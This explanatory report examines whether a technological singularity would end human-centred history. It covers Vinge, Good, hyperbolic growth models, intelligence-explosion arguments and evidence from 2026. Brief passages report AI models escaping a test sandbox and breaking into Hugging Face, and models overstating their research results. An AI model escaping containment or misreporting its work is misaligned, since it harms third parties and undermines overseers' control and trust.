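# The transition to posthumanity: whether a singularity would end human-centred history

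## What is meant by a singularity, posthumanity and human-centred history

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which the creation of greater-than-human intelligence makes change so fast or so deep that human affairs cannot continue as before. Its best-known statement is Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, presented the paper at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. In the abstract, he predicted that within thirty years people would have the technology to build minds greater than their own, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended."

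Those two sentences have different dates. The thirty-year deadline, which ran from 1993 to 2023, applies only to the means. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event itself came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave these dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such promises for thirty years, and Vinge wanted to avoid a deadline that moves forward with every new reader. At the end of 2026, four years of that window remain.

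Vinge based his forecast mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he saw four ways it might come true. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large networks might wake up together with their users. A person and a computer might become so closely linked that the pair would count as one superhuman mind. Biologists might improve the human brain directly. Three of these routes involve people, so Vinge was not simply predicting that machines would push humanity aside. If the forecast failed, he wrote, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, leaving very powerful machines that never woke up.

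Vinge was much less definite about what the end of the human era would mean. He named physical extinction as one possibility and thought it might not be the most frightening one. He also imagined tireless superhuman servants, and with them a universe that people never really understood "but filled with benevolent gods". These outcomes have little in common except that humans are no longer the most capable minds. Whether a singularity would end human-centred history therefore depends a good deal on what "human-centred" means, and before that on what "singularity" means.

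### Where the word came from

Vinge took the word from John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, at second hand. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), the name refers to the point where a mathematical function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity. The function 1/x, for example, grows without limit as x shrinks toward zero, and has no value at zero. Near an *essential* singularity, a function behaves more wildly, coming arbitrarily close to every possible value however close to the point one looks. Von Neumann would have known the technical sense, but nobody can tell from Ulam's paraphrase whether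 he meant it.

Vinge noted that von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind, not superhuman minds. The British statistician I. J. Good added those to the idea in a 1965 paper. He argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought someone would probably build such a machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. Good also called the machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge objected that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

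Vinge had written about the singularity before the NASA paper, in a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*. In his own list of writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

### Three meanings of "singularity"

The word now has at least three meanings, and people often argue past one another because they hold different ones.

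The broadest meaning of "singularity" is accelerating change, in which technology improves at a growing rate until life is transformed. Von Neumann used it in this sense, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil uses it in a similar one. Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* helped popularize the term (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). He expects AI to do everything a human can do by 2029 and the Singularity to come in 2045, when people will have merged with their machines and multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold. He once put the accuracy of his predictions at 86 percent, but *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that some independent estimates are much lower.

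An intelligence explosion is a narrower idea. Its essential feature is a feedback loop in which minds able to design better minds produce generations whose abilities increase rapidly. *Intelligence explosion*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement, uses "singularity" as a shorter name for this loop.

A singularity can also mean a limit to prediction, the point where, in Vinge's words, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". This meaning requires only that people living before that point cannot predict what comes after it. Change could be fast or slow, and its results good or bad.

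Vinge's paper connects the three ideas by arguing that superhuman minds would speed up progress, and that progress so fast, made by such minds, could not be forecast. But one can occur without another. Ordinary research and investment could go on accelerating for a long time without any machine that redesigns itself. An intelligence explosion might have a broadly predictable outcome if its makers had fixed the goals of the resulting minds, just as one can expect a chess champion to win without guessing the moves. And a single very alien mind, thinking no faster than a person, could be as hard to foresee as an intelligence explosion. Falling computing costs are therefore evidence of accelerating change, but have little bearing on whether there will be an intelligence explosion or whether the future can be predicted. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and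 thought that without it there would be only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed.

### Two uses of "posthuman"

Transhumanists, who hold that using technology to go beyond human limits is possible and desirable, call a being "posthuman" if it descends from humans or their technology and is no longer human. Such a being might live far longer than people do, or think in ways they cannot. Posthumanity in this sense is the era or condition in which posthumans are the leading agents, as in Vinge's "Post-Human era". Critical posthumanists, who work mostly in the humanities, use "posthuman" to describe the present. They reject the idea of the human as a self-contained rational individual who stands above animals and apart from tools, and argue that it was wrong long before computers existed. Critical posthumanism makes no forecast about new kinds of beings, but it bears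 on whether humans ought to be the centre of value and knowledge.

### Four senses of "human-centred history"

History can be human-centred in four ways. Humans can be its *authors*, who direct events, or its *subject*, the ones it is about. They can also be its *interpreters*, who can understand what happens and why, or its *measure*, the ones whose good is what counts. These are this report's working distinctions, not established terms. They are useful because a transition could end one without ending the others, as some imagined cases show.

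Suppose a machine administration takes over every large decision, from budgets to treaties, and nobody can overrule it. It deals only with human lives, governs solely for people's benefit, and explains its reasons in language anyone can follow. Humans no longer direct history, but it is still about them, they understand it, and it is directed towards their good.

The subject of history could change even if humans kept control and benefited. Suppose people send machines to settle the planets of other stars. A human assembly sets the machines' charter, reads their reports, approves each major step and spends the proceeds on human welfare. Life on Earth is pleasant and uneventful. After a thousand years, nearly everything worth recording has happened to the machines, and a history of the period would rarely mention humans.

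Interpretation could also fail on its own. People might choose the outcomes they want for their own societies, such as ending a disease or doubling harvests, and machines might reliably deliver them by methods that no human can follow. Humans would still make the choices, and events would still concern and serve them, but no historian could explain how one event led to another. This is the least stable of the four cases because people who cannot follow the methods may also fail to notice when the options put before them have changed. It is then doubtful that they are still directing anything.

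The measure also fails in a stranger case, in which a human society becomes convinced that the minds it has built matter more than its own members, and devotes its farms and cities to helping those minds flourish. People make all the decisions and fully understand them, but the history of the period is a history of their service to the minds. They regard their own losses as justified.

None of the four senses of human-centred history has ever held completely. Nobody directed the Black Death, few people understand the economy they live in, and many already believe that animal suffering matters. A singularity might therefore end a rough human predominance, and should be compared with history as it has been rather than with an ideal of human mastery. With that allowance, the four senses help to sort Vinge's outcomes. Extinction would end all four. His benevolent gods would leave human good as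 the measure, or at least one measure, but humans would no longer understand the course of history and would probably direct little of it.

### How people use the word now

In 2026 several of the people who run AI companies began to speak of the singularity as present or close. The fullest statement came earlier, in *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025), which opens, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, mainly argued that the change would be easy to live through. He expected that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes, and that new abilities would astonish everyone and then become routine. In his words, "the singularity happens bit by bit". He described a feedback loop in which researchers were using AI to do AI research faster, but he called it only a "larval version of recursive self-improvement"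 (AI building better versions of itself).

Altman also wrote that progress follows an exponential curve, which looks vertical ahead and flat behind from wherever one stands. That is a fair description of exponentials, but it fits poorly with the word "singularity" in his title. An exponential curve never reaches infinity at any date, and no point on it differs in kind from any other, so Altman used the word without the break it was coined to describe. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Altman was trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine when, by default, it would not be.

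A year later Altman went further. In an episode of the podcast *Relentless* released on 25 July 2026, he said, "We're now, like, in the singularity" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez also quotes him as saying "This is the moment." Altman expected the result to be "hugely positive". Days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped their closed environment during a security test, reached the internet and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face to complete the test.

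Journalists explained Altman's claim in different ways. ABC News described the singularity as the threshold at which the technology can improve itself, Quiroz-Gutierrez as AI that surpasses humans, and The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* as the point at which humankind can no longer keep up. The industry's leaders also disagreed. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), Elon Musk also said that the singularity had arrived, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity in its "foothills", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred to talk of "the AI exponential". Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia dismissed such talk as "made up". In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined the term, which is a fair complaint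 judging by their published remarks.

Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, offer a definition they credit to Vinge, in which a singularity requires machine intelligence that exceeds human intelligence and repeatedly improves itself. Vinge's paper is looser, since it allows routes without AI and treats further self-improvement as a likely consequence rather than a requirement. Riemer and Peter argue that current models do neither. A model's internal settings stay fixed after training, so the one that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. That is true of any single model, but Good's loop runs from one generation to the next, and a fixed model could keep it going by helping to design its successor. Their better point is that people still start and run each round. Axios likewise reported in August that humans were choosing the research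 goals, validating the results and overseeing the computing infrastructure.

Riemer and Peter also deny that human and machine intelligence can be ranked on a single scale, which would make "surpass" meaningless. But superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, requires only many separate comparisons, not a single scale. In some fields, machines have improved quickly. By August, OpenAI's model Astra had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

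Another critic, Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would involve AI that sets its own goals and sustains itself. The models in the Hugging Face incident, he said, were pursuing a task that humans had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. By this test, humans still direct history. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that people might not notice a singularity. The Week quotes his comparison with a traveller who falls into a black hole, crosses the point of no return and finds that everything seems the same as before. If he is right, the normality of daily life is not evidence for or against Altman's claim, and hardly any observation could refute the idea that a singularity is arriving gradually and unnoticed.

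By December, Altman no longer placed himself inside the singularity, as he had less than five months earlier. "We are on the eve of the singularity," he said in a podcast interview reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*. He now wanted common limits on how fast and how far AI may improve itself. His reasons, quoted by Sanders (2026) in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, touch three of the four senses: people should still be able to understand and predict the future, they should go on thriving, and they should stay in control, which he thought would be harder if they no longer understood what was happening. He did not mention whether history would still be about them. He also did not think the limits had to last forever, "because I think people will get smarter". In 2025 he had expected some people to "plug in" to brain-computer interfaces. If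 that is how they get smarter, the minds that keep up with AI may no longer be human.

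## Why growth might accelerate into a break

The idea that history is speeding up towards a break is based on a simple economic feedback loop. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and for most of history higher output fed more people. The Cold Takes post *A note on historical economic growth* summarises the loop as "more ideas → more output → more people → more ideas".

The loop is strong because many people can use the same idea at once. Only one farmer at a time can use a plough, but any number can use its design, and inventing that design takes the same effort however many use it. If everyone is equally likely to have a good idea, a population twice as large will have twice as many good ideas, and everyone in it can use them all.

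Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, illustrates the effect with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output a year. If a generation of investment doubles the labour, capital and skills, output doubles, because the world effectively has two copies of its economy. If technology doubles as well, both copies become twice as productive and output quadruples. The next generation can therefore invest four times as much, which raises each input from two units to six and output ninefold, to 36. Without the gains in technology, output would only have doubled each generation.

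### A growth rate that rises with size

The simplest equation for such a loop is dY/dt = aY^(1+b). Y is the size of the economy or the population, a sets the pace, and b measures how strongly size feeds back into growth. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, aY^b. When b is 0, the growth rate is always a, and growth is exponential. When b is above 0, the growth rate rises with Y, and growth is hyperbolic. Unlike exponential growth, hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a date one can calculate.

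To see why, consider Y^(−b), which shrinks as Y grows. Under this equation it falls at a constant rate, ab, so it eventually reaches zero, at which point Y is infinite. If Y starts at Y₀, this happens at time T = 1/(abY₀^b).

If a = 0.02, b = 1 and Y₀ = 1, the economy starts out growing at 2 percent a year, a normal rate for a rich country today, and T is 50 years. The economy doubles by year 25, again by the middle of year 38 and again before year 44, so each doubling takes half of the time left. At year 45 it is ten times its original size and growing at 20 percent a year. At year 49 it is growing at 100 percent a year, and at year 50 the formula gives an infinite output. An economy that grew at a steady 2 percent would by then be only 2.7 times its original size. Weaker feedback delays the point at which output becomes infinite, to year 91 if b = 0.55.

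No economy can produce an infinite amount of anything. New ideas take time to spread and factories take time to build, and either delay is enough to keep output finite. The formula must therefore stop describing the world by the end date, but that date does not indicate whether growth will by then have become enormous, levelled off or collapsed.

### Doomsday, 13 November 2026

The best-known use of the formula is in *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), which fitted it to 24 estimates of world population over roughly two thousand years. *Doomsday* argued that most animals compete harder with one another as their numbers grow, but people can communicate and so join forces against nature, which means a larger human population might grow faster. The best-fitting curve was N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99, where t is the year. It corresponds to a b of about 1 and stayed within about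 7 percent of the estimates on average. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, and the paper predicted that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would "be squeezed to death".

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

The joke forecast held up surprisingly well for a while. The real population ran ahead of the formula for thirty years, and Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Population then fell far behind the formula within a generation, and doomsday passed last month with roughly 8.3 billion people alive. A hyperbola is fairly flat until shortly before its end, so a good fit over two thousand years is little evidence that the formula will hold for the last thirty,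 when its predictions become startling.

### Why the population loop worked, and why it broke

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave the curve an economic explanation. In the simplest version of the model, the amount of land is fixed, so extra people push income per person back down to subsistence, and population can grow only as fast as technology. Technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of people, since each has the same chance of inventing something. The growth rate of population is therefore proportional to its size, which is the case b = 1.

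Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. Population growth averaged 0.037 percent a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1, and 0.073 percent from then until 1600. By the 1960s it was about 2 percent. Over the whole series, each additional billion people was associated with annual growth about half a percentage point higher, and leaving out the data before 200 BC hardly changed the result.

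Many things have increased over the past million years, so Kremer also compared regions that had been isolated from one another. When the ice sheets melted, around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. If population drives invention, the larger regions should have developed technology faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars, then mainland Australia, then Tasmania, whose people had lost the ability to make bone tools. The inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer calculated that if population made no difference, there would be only a 1 in 24 chance of the four surviving regions falling in this order. That is suggestive, but a large landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, and four regions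 are too few to separate this effect from that of population.

The loop broke when rising output stopped speeding up population growth. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The average number of children per woman fell from about five in the early 1950s to about two and a half by the late 2010s. The economist Oded Galor, whose account Roodman adopts, argues that better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. In Kremer's fuller model, the loop itself can lead to this decline. Once technology improves faster than population can respond, incomes rise, and at high incomes people choose smaller families.

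Growth in output has slowed less than growth in population, partly because poorer countries such as China have been catching up, but it has stopped accelerating. *Hyperbolic growth*, an archived blog post, lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 1. The first took about a thousand years, the next about 600, and the one that ended in 1975 only 15. The next took 20, and the one after that was taking even longer when the post was written.

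Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, go further and question whether modern productivity growth is even exponential. Across countries and periods, they find that total factor productivity (how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital) tends to rise by a constant amount, whatever its level. In the equation above, b would then equal −1, and the growth rate would fall as productivity rises. If they are right, the recent record offers no support for an approaching break. But people did the research in those economies, so the record cannot show what would happen if machines did it.

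### Jumps instead of a curve

Growth may instead have come in steps. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes world output over two million years as a series of periods of exponential growth, each at a steady rate much faster than the last.

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
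| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson also treats the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years, as an earlier mode. Each new mode then doubled roughly 150 to 240 times as fast as the one before. After another jump of that size, the economy would double every one to two and a half weeks. Some methods of projecting the date gave years that had already passed, and the others gave years from 2067 to 2120.

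Three past jumps, one of them in the size of brains, are very little to extrapolate from. The last row of the table has also proved inaccurate. It projected that industry would dominate by 2020 with a doubling time of about six years, but world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. Hanson's second model, with an industrial doubling time of 15 years, fits better. Using only data up to 1900, it would have predicted twentieth-century growth to within 5 percent, while the model in the table, which Hanson preferred, fell well short. The second model puts the next doubling time anywhere from a few weeks to four years.

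### Roodman's dates

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) adds chance to the smooth curve. In its model, random shocks such as plagues and lucky inventions push output up or down at every moment and affect later growth, so the model gives a range of possible histories. Fitted to world output since 10,000 BC, it gives a b of 0.55 and a median date for infinite output of 2047, give or take 16 years.

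Including estimates from before 10,000 BC moves the median date to 2041, and using annual figures after 1950 as well moves it to 2060. Using only population, whose growth has recently slowed, gives 2175. If the equation is correct, the chance that growth never runs away is about 1 in 10^69 in the preferred version, but whether it is correct is the point in dispute.

Two of Roodman's own results suggest that the model is not quite right. First, growth in the nineteenth century was much faster than the model would have predicted from earlier history, and growth since 1990 has been slower. A smooth curve with b = 0.55 that ended in 2047 would have been rising at about 6.5 percent a year in 2019, but actual growth over the previous two decades averaged less than 4 percent. Second, when Roodman stopped the same series in 2000, the median end date was 2031, and including the next nineteen years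 of ordinary growth moved it to 2047.

Roodman reads the result of infinite output as a sign of instability rather than a literal forecast. In one simulation, growth uses up natural resources faster than sunlight replenishes them, and the explosion turns into a collapse. On this view, steady growth is the odder assumption, because it is very hard to obtain once technology depends on investment like everything else. Robert Solow's standard model produces steady growth only because he assumed that technology improves at a constant rate for reasons outside the economy.

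### How much can ancient data show?

Nobody knows how much the world produced in 5000 BC. The economic historian Gregory Clark, quoted in Asterisk's *GDP*, called the standard estimates for the period before 1820 "as real as the relics peddled around Europe in the Middle Ages". For 10,000 BC, Roodman multiplies an estimate of four million people by an assumed subsistence income of $400 a year. His error margins are 100 percent for that date, 75 percent for the year 1 and still 25 percent for 1700.

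Such errors barely affect Roodman's date, since lowering or raising the old figures by their full margins moves it only to 2050 or 2043. They matter much more for whether growth followed a hyperbola at all. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Garfinkel concluded that growth certainly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but that almost nothing shows it had been speeding up steadily before then. A single change from slow growth to fast would explain the evidence at least as well and would give much less reason to expect another acceleration.

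The AI researcher Paul Christiano granted much of this in a reply below the post. He agreed that a 50 percent error in the population estimate for the year 1 would be enough to erase the apparent speed-up between ancient and medieval times. But he argued that the data after 1500 are better and show growth accelerating over centuries, which a few separate exponentials fit badly. Roodman added in the same discussion that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether b equals 1, while any b above 0 leads to a singularity. Both replies are fair, but the ancient figures remain unreliable. We can be confident that growth sped up enormously between about 1500 and 1960 and has not sped up since. Whether it could do so again depends less on the past pattern of growth than on whether something can replace the lost link by which more output led to more people.

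### Machines as researchers

Machines might replace population growth as a source of new ideas. Richer societies have fewer children, but they can buy more computers. If machines could do research, higher output would pay for more machines, which would produce more ideas and raise output again. This loop would no longer depend on people wanting large families, and a machine can be ready for work within months of leaving the factory, whereas a person needs twenty years or more.

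In Good's intelligence explosion, the researchers would become better as well as more numerous, because each machine could design a more capable one. Improvement could therefore continue without people, but it would not necessarily be fast, since each generation might take longer to design than the last or bring a smaller improvement.

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the missing steps in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as a person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one that surpasses the most intelligent person by as much as that person surpasses a mouse. His argument has three premises.

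1. There will be AI. Evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so human engineers should be able to produce it too, if only by simulating a brain.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+. People will probably build AI by a method that they can extend, so that better hardware or programming gives a better mind. (Having children is a way of making intelligent beings that does not extend like this.)
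3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++. A mind slightly better than ours at designing minds can design one better than itself, and repeating the step many times leads far beyond human ability.

It follows that there will be AI++. Chalmers allows centuries for AI and decades for each later step, and every premise holds only if nothing intervenes, such as a catastrophe or a decision to stop. The argument depends most on the third premise, which requires each gain in intelligence to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence. If a 10 percent better mind can build only a 5 percent better successor, which can build one only 2.5 percent better, and so on, intelligence keeps rising but never gets far above where it began.

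### When the loop speeds up

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that if AI automates AI research, the feedback could outweigh diminishing returns to research. The argument focuses on software because better algorithms could run on existing chips, whereas new chips need factories that take years to build. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* therefore models the supply of computing power as constant and research labour as growing in proportion to the quality of the software.

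Whether progress accelerates then depends on two quantities. The first, usually written λ (lambda), measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once. It is below 1 if they duplicate work or get in each other's way. The second, β (beta), measures how much harder further progress becomes as software improves. If A is the level of software and the software does its own research, then dA/dt is proportional to A^(1+λ−β). This is the growth equation from earlier, with b = λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, which this debate usually writes as r = λ/β being above 1.

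Suppose that software doubles in the first year after AI takes over the research, which also doubles the effective number of researchers. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the last, the second will take nine months and the third less than seven. If this continued indefinitely, all the doublings together would take four years, although physical limits would stop them sooner. If each doubling instead takes two and a half times as much work as the last, the second will take fifteen months and the third almost nineteen. Progress would then slow down, so fully automating research is not enough for an explosion.

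It might still bring a large jump at the start. The same Forethought study defines full automation as the point at which an AI company could replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which comes to 900 times as much thinking. The study predicts a significant extra acceleration, though a smaller one than in the most extreme forecasts, and states that guesswork and subjective judgement heavily influence its results.

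### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that such growth assumptions have far too little support. The hypothesis is that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Thorstad thinks that a claim this large needs unusually strong evidence and that its defenders have not supplied it.

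One of Thorstad's objections is that ideas get harder to find. According to *Summary*, an outline of the paper on the EA Forum, drug and agricultural research have seen rapidly diminishing returns, and Thorstad expects the same of AI. Even a small decline in productivity becomes serious when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

The usual reply is that the supply of researchers compounds as well. Both sides can accept that ideas get harder to find, which β represents, because an explosion requires only that effort grow faster than difficulty. In one version of the model in Roodman's technical paper, a negative exponent measures how much each advance hampers the next, and output can still explode as long as the exponent stays above −9. Data for the United States from 1930 to 2015 suggest a value near −3. But the model lets every input grow with output, including labour, and human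 labour no longer does. The result therefore supports Thorstad's opponents only if machines can replace human researchers. It also concerns the whole economy, with its growing stock of equipment, rather than software running on a constant supply of chips.

Bottlenecks are the more serious problem. A process can go no faster than its slowest essential part. If AI sped up nine-tenths of the work of research without limit and the remaining tenth still took as long as before, research would become at most ten times faster. Thorstad says in the outline of his paper that a single bottleneck would halt an intelligence explosion. That is too strong, because a tenfold speed-up would still transform the field, and researchers often find ways round a bottleneck. But a one-off speed-up, however large, would not make research keep accelerating.

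In AI research, the obvious bottleneck is the computing power needed for experiments. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* considers a case in which computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research output and labour for the rest. Doubling the researchers without adding chips would then raise research output by only about 26 percent. This cuts returns roughly threefold, which in that estimate puts r below 1. The answer depends heavily on how well clever researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, which nobody has measured well. The post proposes measuring this, for instance by giving research teams randomly sized computing budgets and comparing what they achieve.

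Even if r is below 1 with computing power held constant, there could still be a slower feedback loop in which AI earns money that pays the chip industry for more chips. The speed of this loop would depend on how fast people or robots could build factories and power stations. Thorstad's objections are therefore stronger against an explosion that takes weeks or months than against one that takes decades.

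### The evidence in late 2026

AI companies have begun to measure how much AI speeds up their own AI research. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that the company's internal index of AI capability had been rising at a steady rate, and that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

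Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave a different emphasis a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two accounts may be compatible. If every advance takes more work than the last, AI could be supplying the extra work that keeps the index rising at its old pace. The loop would then exist but be too weak to make the index rise faster. The October report is the better evidence because it rests on measurements. Even so, a steady index is hard to interpret, because nobody knows whether ten points at the top of the scale represent as much progress as ten at the bottom.

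Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, tested the step from researchers to ideas more directly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), it asked AI models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the method, so their scores are weak evidence that AI can invent such methods.

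This test covered a single problem, and AI has had important new ideas elsewhere, such as in solving long-standing problems in mathematics. But mathematics may be an easier case for a feedback loop. A computer can check a proof with little computing power, while testing a training method requires training a model, which brings back the computing bottleneck. At the end of 2026, AI does a large share of the labour in AI research, and people still steer most of the research. No published measurement establishes whether r is above 1.

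### Fast growth without the end of human-centred history

Even if the loop closes and world output begins to double every year, or every month, humans could still be the authors, subject, interpreters and measure of history. The Industrial Revolution cut the doubling time of the world economy from centuries to decades, and people went on directing events at least as much as they had before. Faster machines could likewise produce more of what people choose and enjoy.

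Extreme speed would make this harder. If output doubled every 2.3 weeks, near the slow end of Hanson's range of one to two and a half weeks, it would grow about six-million-fold between one annual budget and the next. No parliament could review such an economy item by item. It could set rules in advance for what the machines may do or how fast they may expand, but the outcome would then depend on whether the machines and their owners followed those rules, which can't be predicted from the growth rate.

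The statistics might also stop measuring human welfare. Roodman imagines that, a century from now, AI may be compiling the world's economic accounts and including the welfare of artificial minds, which would vastly outnumber people. World output could then soar while human living standards stayed the same.

Human-centred history could also end without rapid growth. Machines could take over running companies and ministries, one post at a time, in an economy that never grew faster than 2 percent a year. People would have stopped directing events without any unusual change in world output.

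## Whether anyone can see past the transition

Growth rates are little guide to how anyone would live once greater-than-human minds existed. Vinge doubted that people could find out much more by other means. If he was right, nobody can work out beforehand whether humans would still be history's authors, subject, interpreters or measure.

### The wall across the future

Vinge thought science fiction writers had met the problem first. They had once placed their most extravagant technologies millions of years in the future, but their careful extrapolations now led to minds only decades away that no writer knew how to portray. They felt "an opaque wall across the future".

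Chess gives a reason to expect that we cannot see past the transition. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play those moves and would then be at least as strong as Deep Blue. Weaker players therefore cannot predict all its moves. Arbital's entry *Vinge's Principle* extends this to every domain too complicated for perfect play, which excludes noughts and crosses because anybody can learn to play it perfectly. Running an economy is far more complicated than chess, so a mind much better at it than we are would regularly do things we had not thought of.

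Vinge himself argued by comparison with the rise of humankind. Other animals mostly adapt at the pace of natural selection, which tests each change by whether its bearers live or die. People can test ideas in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A superhuman mind would run such tests faster still, and Vinge inferred that its era would differ from the human past as much as humans differ from the lower animals. He had only this analogy for what might happen a month or a day after such a mind arrived.

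The analogy suggests how large the change might be, but it does not show that we would be as helpless to foresee it as a chimpanzee is to foresee a parliament. Unlike chimpanzees, people have mathematics and write forecasts, and they can reason about things they cannot picture, such as a space with ten dimensions. Vinge also distinguished a mind that is merely faster from one that thinks in a better way. A human-like mind running a million times faster would outpace us but would think in familiar ways. He doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even after a thousand years of running at high speed. Our foresight would be blocked only by minds that differ from ours as much as ours differ from a dog's.

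Vinge later put the claim more cautiously. In *Singularity* (1998), a message that Hanson forwarded to a mailing list, he wrote that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. In another message headed *Singularity* (1998), Hanson concluded that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though Vinge "for some reason still likes to use that word".

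### Simon's dilemma

The theorist of history Zoltán Boldizsár Simon means the title of his *Why We Can't Know Anything about a Truly Posthuman Future* (2022) literally. He defines a truly posthuman future as one whose leading beings have escaped human cognitive and biological limits. He argues that people who describe such a future must use human logic and values, so the future they describe remains a human one. In his view, if they instead accept that it would be wholly other, they must also accept that they cannot understand it and that it would be detached from human values. He mainly criticises Kurzweil, who expects intelligence to spread through the cosmos and create the universe it wants. Kurzweil thereby claims to know the aims of minds that he defines as exceeding human capacities.

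Simon is right about Kurzweil, who has no evidence for those aims. But the dilemma proves less than Simon claims in his title. Physicists use human concepts to describe neutron stars, so a description made with human concepts need not describe something human. And the claim that posthuman minds would be detached from human values also describes what they would be like. If nobody can know anything about them, nobody can know that, and they might turn out to share some of our values. In *AGI as an Outside View*, from the same volume, the philosopher Reza Negarestani warns that speculation about future intelligence that ignores what we take ourselves to be "degenerates into negative theology", the practice of describing God only by what God is not.

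Simon still wants people to imagine posthuman futures, because doing so makes them examine their own motives and norms. The philosopher David Roden (2011) takes a middle position, holding that posthumans may be intelligible in principle but that humans could learn how posthumans differ from them only once posthumans begin to emerge.

### Popper's argument against predicting history

The philosopher Karl Popper made a more general argument, which does not require superhuman minds. He directed it at historicism, the belief that history follows laws or patterns that make its course predictable. His chief example was Marx, who expected capitalism to give way inevitably to socialism. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, takes the argument's five steps from Popper's own summary.

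1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. We therefore cannot predict the future course of history.
4. There can therefore be no theoretical science of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Historicism, which needs such a science, therefore fails.

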